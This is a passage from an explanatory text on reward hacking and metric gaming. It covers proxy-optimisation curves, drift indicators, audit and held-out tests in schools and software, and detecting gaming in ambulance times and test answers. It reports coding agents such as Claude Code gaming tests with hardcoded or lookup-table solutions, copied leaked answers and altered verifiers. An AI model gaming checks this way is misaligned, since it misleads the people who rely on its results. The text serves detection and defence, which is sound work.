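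Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, identify four ways true quality can change as optimisation of a proxy increases: it can improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline from the start. In their analysis, the pattern depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the proxy score at each extreme of the score's range. If quality improves with the score among the lowest-scoring outputs but worsens among the highest-scoring, it rises and then falls as optimisation increases. If the proxy is at odds with the objective throughout, the best policy is not to optimise at all.

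They also state a theorem that, for best-of-*n* and similar methods, the curve has at most one turning point whatever the true reward looks like. This is too strong. Suppose that an output is good (worth 1) if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and is otherwise worthless. The expected quality of the best of *n* is then

0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The curve starts at 0.31, rises to 0.42 at three draws, falls to 0.18 at about fifteen, and then climbs to 0.95 at 300. A team that stopped at the first decline would settle for three draws. Real metrics may seldom behave this way, but the possibility is a good reason to test a wide range of optimisation pressure and look at the points before fitting a curve that allows only one peak.

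### Two running indicators

During a long training run, a team may want a warning before the whole curve is available. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) defines two indicators and tries them on a legal-reasoning model. Both need proxy scores *P* and independent measurements *Q* of the model's current outputs.

The *rolling correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the two over a recent window of length *W*:

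*C*(*t*) = corr(*P*, *Q*) over the period from *t* − *W* to *t*.

A value near 1 means that the two still move together, and a value near zero or below suggests that they have separated.

The *regret gap* compares how much each measure has gained since the start:

RG(*t*) = [*P*(*t*) − *P*(0)] − α[*Q*(*t*) − *Q*(0)].

Here *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are smoothed averages, and α is a conversion rate unrelated to the α in the earlier curves. This α equals the covariance of *P* and *Q* divided by the variance of *Q*, both calculated over a warm-up period in which the two measures are assumed to move together. Sahoo and Shenk use the first tenth of training. Subtracting the starting values removes any constant offset, and α puts the two measures on the same scale, so the regret gap avoids two weaknesses of Wahi's signed gap.

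In the invented series below, the proxy gains two points for every point the objective gains during the warm-up (checkpoints 0 to 2), so α = 2. The correlation uses the latest four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Proxy | Objective | Rolling correlation | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
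| 5 | 10 | 3 | 0.72 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | −0.72 | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 | −0.99 | 12 |

The objective peaks at checkpoint 4. The regret gap becomes nonzero at that point, while the objective is still higher than at earlier checkpoints. The correlation is still strongly positive at checkpoint 5, after the decline has begun, because most of its window covers the period before the decline. A shorter window would react sooner but be noisier.

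### False alarms and misses

The regret gap gives a false alarm whenever the objective improves more slowly than it did in the warm-up. This happens in any process with diminishing returns and when the objective nears its maximum. If the objective in the table had continued from 3.5 to 3.6 and 3.7, the gap would have kept growing even though the objective was still improving.

The indicator's worst failure comes from the warm-up assumption. Suppose the proxy does harm from the first step, with *P* running 0, 1, 2, 3 and *Q* running 0, −1, −2, −3. The fitted α is −1, so the regret gap is *P* + *Q*, which stays at zero while the objective falls. Something similar happened in Sahoo and Shenk's own experiment, where accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, inside the period they used to set α.

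Correlation can fall without any drift, as it did among the top scorers in the noise model. It also varies by chance. With 128 independent outputs in the window and no real relationship, chance alone often produces values between about −0.18 and 0.18. Sahoo and Shenk's final value of −0.020, from a window of that size, is thus evidence of no relationship, and they rightly do not read it as a reversal. Their correlation stayed near zero for the whole run, so it could not have shown when the metric stopped tracking the objective.

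The correlation can also stay high while the objective falls. For example, one batch of three outputs might have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true qualities of 3, 4 and 5, and a later batch might have proxy scores of 4, 5 and 6 and true qualities of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 within each batch, so calculating it batch by batch would not reveal that average quality has halved from 4 to 2 while the average proxy score has risen from 2 to 5.

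*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises teams to watch the relationship between proxy and quality, not just the rising score. This works only if the sample comes from what the optimiser is producing now. The easiest mistake is to check the correlation only on old cases. A team might have 100 programs from before the agent's training, with visible and held-out scores that correlate at 0.9. Scoring them again next month will give 0.9 again, because neither the programs nor the tests have changed. But the agent may by then be writing lookup tables, and none of the 100 programs is a lookup table.

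Both indicators already require measurements of the objective, so the simplest safeguard is to plot their average too. In the table, the average falls at checkpoint 5, one step before the correlation turns negative. An alarm from either indicator is a reason to collect more measurements at that level of pressure.

### Stopping before the decline

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 30,400 combinations of settings in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and a path beside a cliff. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but the number of states in the environment made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends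 on this mixture of environments and proxies, so it is no guide to the rate in deployed systems.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule that needs no measurements of the objective during training. It represents the policy's behaviour as a list of numbers, η, that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The rule requires a known upper bound, θ, on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase fastest.

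If training moves behaviour in a direction at angle φ to the proxy's, the proxy rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further θ away, at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. The true reward still rises as long as that total is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of gain).

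With θ = 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below half of the maximum possible. With θ = 10 degrees, the threshold is about 17% of the maximum. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so implementations should follow the formal statement in Corollary 1.

The guarantee depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the result can be as bad as unrestricted optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how the proxy was learned, or from a limited number of expensive evaluations of the true reward, so the rule still needs an independent measure. It also needs an estimate of η, which is resource-intensive and noisy to obtain in large environments. The rule further assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of movement keeps shrinking. This assumption matters less, because if it fails, the rule may stop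 at a poor point but still avoids the decline.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but on average it also lost about 10% of the true reward in the randomly generated environments, 30% on the ordinary grids and 44% beside the cliff. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In most of the runs, the true reward would not have declined even without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. A team that can measure the objective at several levels of pressure can usually optimise further by using the measured curve to decide when to stop.

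## Held-out tests and audit measures

Schools and software teams that need an independent measure usually get one from a second test. Pupils' gains on one algebra exam should carry over to any other fair algebra test if they have learned algebra, but not if they have learned only the habits of that exam. Education researchers call the second test an *audit test*, and in software it is called a *held-out test*.

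### What the comparison assumes

Suppose that the visible score rises by ΔV and the audit score by ΔA, in the same units. Part of the visible gain is real (*g*) and part is specific to that test (*s*). The audit picks up some share *k* of the real gain, and its score also shifts by an amount *e* if different people take it or the same people try less hard. Then

ΔV = *g* + *s*

ΔA = *kg* + *e*

ΔV − ΔA = *s* + (1 − *k*)*g* − *e*

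The gap equals the test-specific gain only if *k* = 1 and *e* = 0. Suppose the visible score rises by 10 points and the audit score by 4. If both conditions hold, 6 of the 10 points are specific to the visible test. But the same figures could come from 10 points of real learning if the audit covers only 40% of it, or if reduced effort lowers the audit score by 6 points.

The comparison therefore works only if both tests measure the same objective, nobody is optimising for the audit test, and similar people take that test each time with similar effort. Most disputes about the school evidence concern one of these conditions.

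### State tests against a national test

The usual audit in American schools is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. It covers a broad range of material, and teachers rarely prepare pupils for it because the results have no consequences for pupils or schools.

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and penalties for schools, and scores rose sharply. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the gains reflected real learning. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites it among several studies that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. An earlier review of the Kentucky test by Ronald Hambleton and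 colleagues found that fourth-graders gained about three-quarters of a standard deviation in reading on the state test and nothing on NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers said that test preparation and familiarity with the test deserved much more credit for the early gains than better knowledge or skills.

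Other states showed similar gaps. Eighth-grade mathematics scores on New York's state test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents publicly called the state results misleading and promised less predictable tests. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

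Pressure on a metric can evidently produce learning and inflation at the same time. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that Texas fourth-graders improved significantly more in NAEP mathematics than pupils nationally, although less than they did on the Texas test. Dee and Jacob (2009) studied the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which required every state to hold schools accountable for test results, by comparing states that already had such a system with states that did not. They estimated that by 2007 the Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.22 standard deviations. All of these comparisons predate the reanalysis of state and NAEP trends by Reardon, Ho and Min (2026).

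NAEP scores can mislead too. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average appeared to rise by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, with a standard error of 2.1. But an analysis by Lauress Wise shows that NAEP left 3.9% of pupils out of the average in 1994 and 8.9% in 1998, all of them with disabilities or limited English. If these pupils would have scored below average, leaving more of them out raised the average without any learning. That increase is a positive *e* in the equation above, and it makes inflation look smaller than it is.

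### Do the two tests share an objective?

Soon after the No Child Left Behind Act, a panel advising NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could explain any gap between the two gains. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, reject this argument. A gain that disappears when the format changes is a warning sign, because hardly anyone wants pupils to learn a question format for its own sake.

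Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, raises a stronger objection in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010). He asks why pupils should do equally well on tests written to different standards. He lists 26 topics in data analysis and probability that appear in the early-grade standards of only one or two of four states. A teacher who follows one state's standards cannot cover everything that another test might contain.

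Both arguments are reasonable, and they apply to different kinds of gap. If pupils do badly on topics outside their curriculum, *k* is below 1 and the gap is weak evidence of inflation. The gap is much stronger evidence if they do badly on curriculum topics that the state test leaves out, or on familiar topics in an unfamiliar form. Jacob's comparison of individual questions in Texas shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Differences in skills and format explained why fourth-graders had gained more on the state test, but not the trend among eighth-graders.

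### Phelps's objection about effort

Phelps also objects to using low-stakes tests as audits at all. In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017), he argues that their scores are far less reliable than high-stakes scores, largely because pupils have no reason to try. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Beware of test scores masquerading as data* (2015) quotes his further point that effort varies differently across demographic groups.

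Koretz and Béguin point out that low effort matters less for trends than for levels. If boredom lowers pupils' audit scores by the same five points each year, their measured gain stays the same. Only a change in effort affects *e*. Falling effort could explain the Kentucky reading result only if effort on NAEP fell fast enough to hide three-quarters of a standard deviation of real learning, which seems unlikely. Differences in effort between groups matter more when researchers compare groups in a single year, or when the mix of pupils changes.

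In a 1991 study that Phelps describes in detail, Koretz and three colleagues checked directly whether pupils made less effort on a test without stakes. An unnamed school district had replaced one commercial test, Test C, with another, Test B. Four years after the district last used Test C, the researchers gave it to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Their mathematics scores were about half a school year below what the district's Test B results implied. The researchers then gave another sample of pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind and no stakes. These pupils scored about as well as the district had on the regular test, or slightly better.

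Phelps argues that high stakes on the regular test should have motivated pupils to do better on it than on the no-stakes version, and that if the regular test had no stakes, the study reveals nothing about high stakes. But the stakes may have fallen on teachers and schools, which would give young children little reason to try harder. In any case, the result counts against low effort as the explanation for the gap. It also counts against leaked questions, because the pupils did just as well on new ones. Phelps's other criticisms are stronger. The researchers never named the district or the tests, so nobody can repeat the study, and the mathematics curriculum may have changed in those four years.

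Phelps attributes inflated scores to lax security. In the 1980s a doctor named John Cannell discovered that every state using certain commercial tests claimed to be above the national average. Most of those tests had no formal stakes, but schools often kept the booklets and reused the same questions year after year. Phelps takes this as evidence that inflation requires lax security but not high stakes. His data support the claim about stakes better than the claim about security. In a regression across 20 states, having a high-stakes test was associated with about 6.5 points less inflation on the commercial tests (*p* = 0.085), while security and the rotation of questions had no detectable effect. Phelps acknowledges that the security data are poor, since some states may have described a different test. To measure inflation, he had to subtract each state's standing on NAEP, so his analysis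 also relies on a low-stakes test.

### Audit questions inside the test

To address the effort problem, Koretz and Béguin proposed the *self-monitoring assessment*, which places audit questions inside the high-stakes test so that pupils have the same reason to try on every question. The audit questions cover the same objective but avoid the patterns that make the rest of the test predictable.

In questions on Pythagoras' theorem, test writers usually choose right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, because pupils cannot work out most square roots by hand. Test-preparation books therefore advise pupils to memorise 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorised these can find the missing side without knowing the theorem. A suitable audit question allows a calculator and has an answer that is not a whole number.

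Koretz and Béguin distinguish two kinds of preparation that audit questions can reveal. In *coaching*, teachers concentrate on incidental details of the test, such as the kinds of triangle that usually appear on it. In *reallocation*, they move time from topics that the test omits to topics that it includes. Pupils then know more about the tested topics, but the total score overstates their grasp of the whole subject. An audit needs questions on familiar topics in a new style to detect coaching, and questions on the neglected topics to detect reallocation.

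If test designers include audit questions from the first year, they can measure how hard these are compared with ordinary questions before coaching begins. But nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have time to notice the audit questions. If the designers wait a few years, they can study test-preparation books and write better audit questions, but coaching will already have affected the comparison with ordinary questions.

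The missing baseline matters because of how testing agencies compare different years. They repeat some questions, called linking items, and treat better performance on them as evidence that pupils have improved. If teachers have coached pupils on the linking items, the agency mistakes the effect of coaching for real improvement. New audit questions then look harder than they are, and the designers underestimate inflation. To avoid this, designers can calibrate several sets of audit questions together in the first year and use a different set each year. They can also give both kinds of question to pupils in a place where the test has no stakes, but those pupils may not try hard. Koretz and Béguin mention one such trial in which most high-school students skipped the difficult written questions.

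Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried the idea three times in New York, where officials already accepted that scores were inflated. They first put six audit questions in a separate test that the state used to try out new material, but the samples were small and pupils may not have tried hard. They then put up to four in the live test, which gave large samples but very few audit questions per pupil. For the third audit, they used questions that the state had added to its test to cover standards it had never tested before.

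The audit questions might have been harder than the others, so the researchers tested whether the difference in scores between the two kinds of question was larger where earlier research predicted more coaching. It often was. The difference varied as expected with school poverty, and with whether a pupil had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before, since teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on such pupils. But several of the trials found no effect, so the method can detect inflation but does not yet do so reliably. In a 2020 remark that the Nonpartisan Education Review reproduces, Koretz said that this and other proposals for redesigning tests "have not affected practice".

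### Held-out tests for code

Some of these problems are easier to handle in software, because boredom can't affect the results and a developer can run both suites on exactly the same program. It is still difficult to choose held-out tests that a flawed program will fail and a sound one will pass.

SpecBench's held-out tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, while held-out scores varied widely. For example, the gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search procedures they tried.

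The gap also grew with the size of the task. The paper's headline figure is 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though its detailed results give 27. This figure describes bad cases because it tracks the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds. At 27 points per tenfold increase, going from the smallest task (1,500 lines) to the largest (110,000) would add about 50 points. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 among those over 25,000. But size explains only part of the pattern (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues note that some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

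They attribute the trend to the number of connections between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. This is plausible, but it makes the gap harder to interpret. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent with limited ability will show a gap even if it isn't gaming the tests. Consistent with this, weaker models had larger gaps. A useful control would be to have some agents work from the specification alone, without the visible tests. If their programs scored 80% on the visible suite and 60% on the held-out suite, a 20-point gap would be normal for that task, and only a gap beyond 20 points would need another explanation.

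In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) built their held-out tests differently and found them much less useful. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a solution template, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The agent could edit all of these files. They withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also asked a language model to judge whether each solution was legitimate, and they reviewed suspicious cases themselves.

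On the 145 clearly specified problems, Claude Code produced about 30 "heuristic" solutions, which did not solve the problem in general. One kind tried every possibility for small inputs and returned a fixed answer for large ones. About 24 of the 30 failed the visible tests, and the held-out tests flagged three of the six that passed. Across the three agents in the study, the held-out tests flagged nine solutions that had passed every visible test. Four of these were honest attempts that failed a single held-out test, for reasons such as a missed edge case or slow code.

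The language-model judges did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and had no known misses, and GPT-4.1 made no known errors. However, there were only 12 clear cases to find. People also reviewed mainly the solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so an exploit that fooled every detector would probably have been counted as an honest solution.

The two studies are compatible. A random subset of the original tests is good at exposing memorised answers, and no solution with memorised answers to a clearly specified problem passed all of EvilGenie's held-out tests. But if the original tests rarely include a difficult large input, a random subset will rarely include one either. SpecBench's combined tests expose failures that the visible suite cannot, but the resulting gap reflects difficulty as well as gaming.

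### How a held-out test wears out

The three heuristic solutions passed every test because the visible and hidden suites missed the same faults. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the hidden tests. If the same person writes both suites, or draws both from one pool, more optimisation against the visible tests can produce programs that pass the hidden ones without being any better. In the equation, some of the test-specific gain *s* then raises the audit score too, so the gap shrinks while the inflation remains.

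*Leaked answers* have a similar effect. In SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, agents make changes to real software projects. If a project is public, its developers' own solution may be online or in the project's history, and an agent that finds it can submit a copy. The copy should pass the hidden tests, which were meant to accept that solution. In June 2026 Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, audited the benchmark for solutions that agents had retrieved this way. Such an audit has to examine what the agent opened and downloaded, because an agent can score highly on both suites whether it wrote the solution or found it.

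*Repeated queries* can make a held-out test less reliable even if nobody ever sees its questions. Suppose a team has 100 versions of a program, each of which would pass 70% of all the tests anyone might write. The team runs every version on the same 100 held-out tests and keeps the one with the highest score, which amounts to best-of-*n* selection on the audit itself. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors above average, so the chosen version will appear to pass roughly 81% of tests when its true rate is 70%.

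The damage can be worse when each query depends on earlier answers. A developer who tries hundreds of small changes and combines those that raise the held-out score will accumulate many small gains that are due to luck. Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) with randomly labelled data. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but one whose features were chosen using the held-out data scored above 60% on those data.

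Their remedy places a program between the developer and the held-out data. For each query, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, from which the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out data.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the held-out answer, also with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
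4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 90% in training and 88% on the held-out data, the method would usually report 90% and use none of the budget. If the held-out score were 70%, it would report a figure near 70% and use up one unit. Developers can therefore ask many questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. On the random data, this method correctly reported accuracy close to 50%.

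The method has limits that matter for testing programs. It assumes that both sets of data are random samples from the same source, so their scores should normally agree. SpecBench's suites differ by design, so almost every query might use up some of the budget. The noise also has to be large enough to hide individual results, which is a serious problem with a suite of about 90 tests. The method also doesn't address shared blind spots or leaked answers.

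### Size, secrecy and renewal

The size of a held-out suite should depend on the rarest fault worth catching. If a flawed program fails a share *f* of possible tests, then *m* tests drawn independently will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

Ten tests, the maximum in EvilGenie, have a 40% chance of catching a program that fails on 5% of inputs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 tests, or 299 if the program fails on 1% of inputs. These figures assume that the tests cover the right kinds of input. If the pool of tests misses one kind, adding another hundred from that pool won't help, but a handful from a new source might. It is therefore sensible to draw part of the suite at random from the same pool as the visible tests, to catch memorisation, and to have someone who has not seen the visible tests write the rest from the specification. A reference solution should pass all of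 them. In EvilGenie, nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers, and agents hardcoded answers far more often on those problems.

To keep held-out tests secret, the team should store them where the agent cannot reach them and run them only after it has finished. EvilGenie ran its hidden tests after the agents had finished and did not tell them that the tests existed. If the task comes from a public project, the team also needs to block access to the original solution, or at least record every page and file the agent opens.

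When details of a held-out test reach the people or agents being judged, the team should move that test to the visible suite and replace it with a new one. Some tests will inevitably be exposed this way, because developers need to see failing cases to fix their programs. The team can keep results comparable by adapting Koretz and Béguin's rotating sets. It can write several sets at the start, measure their difficulty on the same programs, and introduce an unused set each round. If the whole suite changed at once, the team couldn't tell whether the programs had become worse or the tests harder.

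Access to results should also be limited, and the agent should receive no held-out scores. People who choose between versions might receive only an occasional pass or fail against a mark set in advance, while someone outside the team can hold the detailed results and count the queries. A final test set that nobody uses until the choice is made gives an estimate that the selection has not biased. Where people are being judged, it also helps if the audit cannot identify them. Phelps and the researchers he criticises largely agree on this point. He trusts NAEP to be free of manipulation because nobody can trace its samples to a particular school, so schools have neither the means nor the motive to raise the score.

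## Finding gaming channels and detecting their use

A held-out test can show that a score is inflated without showing how, and a gaming channel has to be found before it can be closed. One way to find these channels is to draw a *channel map*, which traces every route by which someone's actions can change the score and marks the routes that bypass the objective. The marked routes also help investigators work out what evidence of gaming to look for.

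### Drawing the map

Channel maps can borrow the notation of *causal influence diagrams*, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent might have reason to influence. It proves that an agent making a single decision can gain by controlling a variable only if arrows lead from the decision to that variable and then on to the agent's reward. The diagram can therefore rule an incentive out, but whether a possible incentive is real depends on the sizes of the effects.

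The arrows alone do not show which routes are gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change something about themselves to get a better decision from an algorithm. They call the change improvement if it also changes the outcome being predicted, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. Suppose a lender's model gives higher scores to applicants with few debts and a certain brand of phone. Paying off a debt may make someone more likely to repay the next loan, but buying the phone will not. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a scoring rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Past scores are therefore not enough to label the routes, and someone has to know what affects what or find out by experiment.

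A map can be drawn backwards from the reward:

1. Write down the number that brings the reward, then everything that directly determines it.
2. Do the same for each of those things, until every route ends at an action of the optimiser or at something it cannot affect.
3. Check each arrow against what the optimiser can really read, change or choose. For software, this means going through the actual file permissions and network access, since people often remember these wrongly.
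4. For each route, ask whether the objective would improve if someone used that route and changed nothing else. If it would not, the route is a gaming channel.

### The coding agent's map

Suppose the user accepts a program if it passes 90% of the visible tests. The score is the number of recorded passes divided by the number of tests counted. A verifier runs the program on each test input, compares the output with the expected one, and records the result. On the honest route, the agent writes code that follows the specification more closely, so more outputs are correct. This route counts as honest because it passes through the program's correctness, which affects both the test results and how well the software works later. The objective, how well the software works in use, is not itself on the route, because people use the software only after the tests.

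The other routes bypass correctness:

| Part of the map | How the score can rise without better software | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | The program treats known test inputs differently from all others | The score collapses on new inputs of the same kind |
| Task selection | Difficult tests or tasks drop out of the count | Fewer tests count, or the mix becomes easier |
| Records | A result changes after the test has run | The record disagrees with a rerun or a separate log |
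| Verifier | The checking code comes to accept wrong outputs | The code differs from a protected copy, or a program known to be bad passes |
| Leaked answers | The agent copies a solution that it was supposed to work out | The transcript shows where the answer came from |
| Threshold | Effort or alteration goes to cases just short of the mark | Too many results just past the mark and too few just short of it |

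The lookup-table compiler combined two of these channels, the test inputs and the leaked answers. A threshold makes a small change to a borderline case worth much more than the same change elsewhere, but unlike the other channels, it does not raise any score by itself.

Whether copying is gaming depends on the objective. Someone who only wants a working compiler may be happy with a correct copy of an existing one, if the licence allows it. But in a benchmark meant to measure an agent's programming ability, the same copy provides no evidence of that ability. The objective therefore needs to be clearly stated before anyone can identify which routes to a high score count as gaming.

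### Bunching at a threshold

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. From 2002 to 2005 the target counted heavily towards each service's public star rating, and chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, examine how the services responded. A service could improve its figure honestly by getting vehicles to patients sooner. It could also game the figure by changing which calls it classed as category A, when it started the clock, or what response time it recorded.

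The Commission for Health Improvement, an NHS inspectorate, discovered that one service had "corrected" response times of more than 8 minutes to less than 8. A later analysis of data from every English service found such corrections in about a third of them. A graph of the number of calls at each response time should decline raggedly, with no obvious jump at 8 minutes. Some services had a small step there, and one had a large spike. Another had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute.

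Where a graph had a clear break, the Commission fitted a line to the number of calls at each time from 7:01 to 8:00. It then extended the line over the next minute and compared the prediction with the recorded number. For most of the breaks it judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval.

This test is better at detecting a break than at measuring its size, because the moved calls also distort the prediction. Suppose the true numbers of calls in the six ten-second intervals before 8 minutes are 100, 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90, and the numbers in the next six continue down to 78. Staff then move 60 calls by taking ten from each of the later intervals and recording them in the last interval before 8 minutes. A straight line fitted to the recorded numbers for the minute before 8 minutes now slopes upwards and predicts 867 calls in the following minute. Only 438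 are recorded there, so the apparent shortfall is 429. Fitting the line without the last ten seconds gives a prediction of 498 and the correct shortfall of 60.

Each of the three channels should have a different effect on the graph. Altering recorded times moves calls from just after 8 minutes to just before, so the surplus before 8 minutes matches the shortfall after it. If staff move late calls out of category A, there is a shortfall after 8 minutes with no surplus before it, and those calls appear in another category. Starting the clock 30 seconds late shifts the whole graph to the left without leaving a break, so a smooth graph does not rule out gaming.

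Real effort can also produce some bunching, since a crew that hurries to arrive in 7 minutes 55 seconds adds to the count just before 8 minutes. Checking the records settles whether the times were altered. A 2007 audit report on the former Wiltshire Ambulance Service found that control-room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls in about 16 months. The inspectorate had already identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

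Even so, the target seems to have brought real gains. The Commission estimated that corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The number of English services meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without the star ratings, and both still reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time.

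But the 6% figure covers only altered times. The share of emergency calls put in category A also varied fivefold between services, and this variation persisted from 2001 to 2005. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's urgency after the job was over. Bevan and Hamblin consider these problems of definition more troubling than the altered times. Ambulances probably reached many patients sooner, but nobody knows how much of the reported gain this explains.

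### Improbable answers

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used years of test data from Chicago's public schools to look for teachers who had changed pupils' answer sheets. They combined two signs of cheating, one in the scores and one in the answers.

One sign that a teacher has altered pupils' answers is a large gain in scores that disappears the following year, since pupils who have really learned more should keep most of the benefit. Another is a pattern of answers that honest pupils would be very unlikely to produce. To find such patterns, Jacob and Levitt first estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each option on each question, given the pupil's other scores and background. They then searched each class for the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions. They also checked whether answers across the class were unusually similar, whether this similarity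 was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

Suppose that each of 20 pupils has an even chance of answering any question correctly. The chance that one pupil gets six particular questions right is 1 in 64. If the pupils answer independently, the chance that at least 12 of the 20 do so is about 2 in 100 million billion. But classmates have had the same lessons, so their answers are not independent. A teacher who explained fractions well could produce a run of correct answers on fractions, so one unusual run is not enough to accuse anyone.

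Using both signs reduces this problem. If 5% of honest classes look suspicious on each sign, and the signs are unrelated among honest classes, only 0.25% should look suspicious on both, which is two or three classes in 1,000. If 45 out of 1,000 do, most of them need another explanation. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary-school classrooms each year. They describe this as a minimum because the method detects clumsy alterations most easily. A teacher who scattered the changes, or taught the leaked questions in advance, would be harder to detect.

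In 2002 Chicago's school authorities let Jacob and Levitt check the method with a retest. They retested suspicious classes and, for comparison, classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns. Outside staff handled the answer sheets. The suspicious classes lost more than a full grade level on average, while the comparison classes kept their gains. Without the comparison classes, a critic could have blamed the losses on pupils not trying as hard on a second test.

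Some of these patterns also apply to software. A program that passes difficult tests but fails easier ones of the same kind is worth inspecting, as are several programs that give the same unusual wrong output.

### Ranking agents on the same cases

The US government contracts with private companies to provide health insurance and pays them more for members with more diagnoses. Some companies report diagnoses that their members do not have, which is called *upcoding*. A high rate of diagnoses may indicate upcoding, but it may also mean that a company's members are sicker. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to decide which companies to audit first.

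In their model, insurer *p* has members whose true rate of some diagnosis is *d\**. It reports the rate *d* that maximises

R(*d*) − λ · c(*d* − *d\**).

R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating, which might include the risk of a penalty. The number λ measures how strongly that cost deters the insurer, so an insurer with a low λ is more willing to game.

Suppose R(*d*) = *d* and c(*x*) = *x*². The insurer then reports *d\** + 1/(2λ). Insurer 1 has healthy members, so its true rate is only 5%. Its λ is 10, so it reports 10%. Insurer 2 has a true rate of 12% and a λ of 30, so it reports about 13.7%. An auditor who ranks the two by reported rate will audit Insurer 2 first, although Insurer 1 exaggerated by 5 percentage points and Insurer 2 by less than 2.

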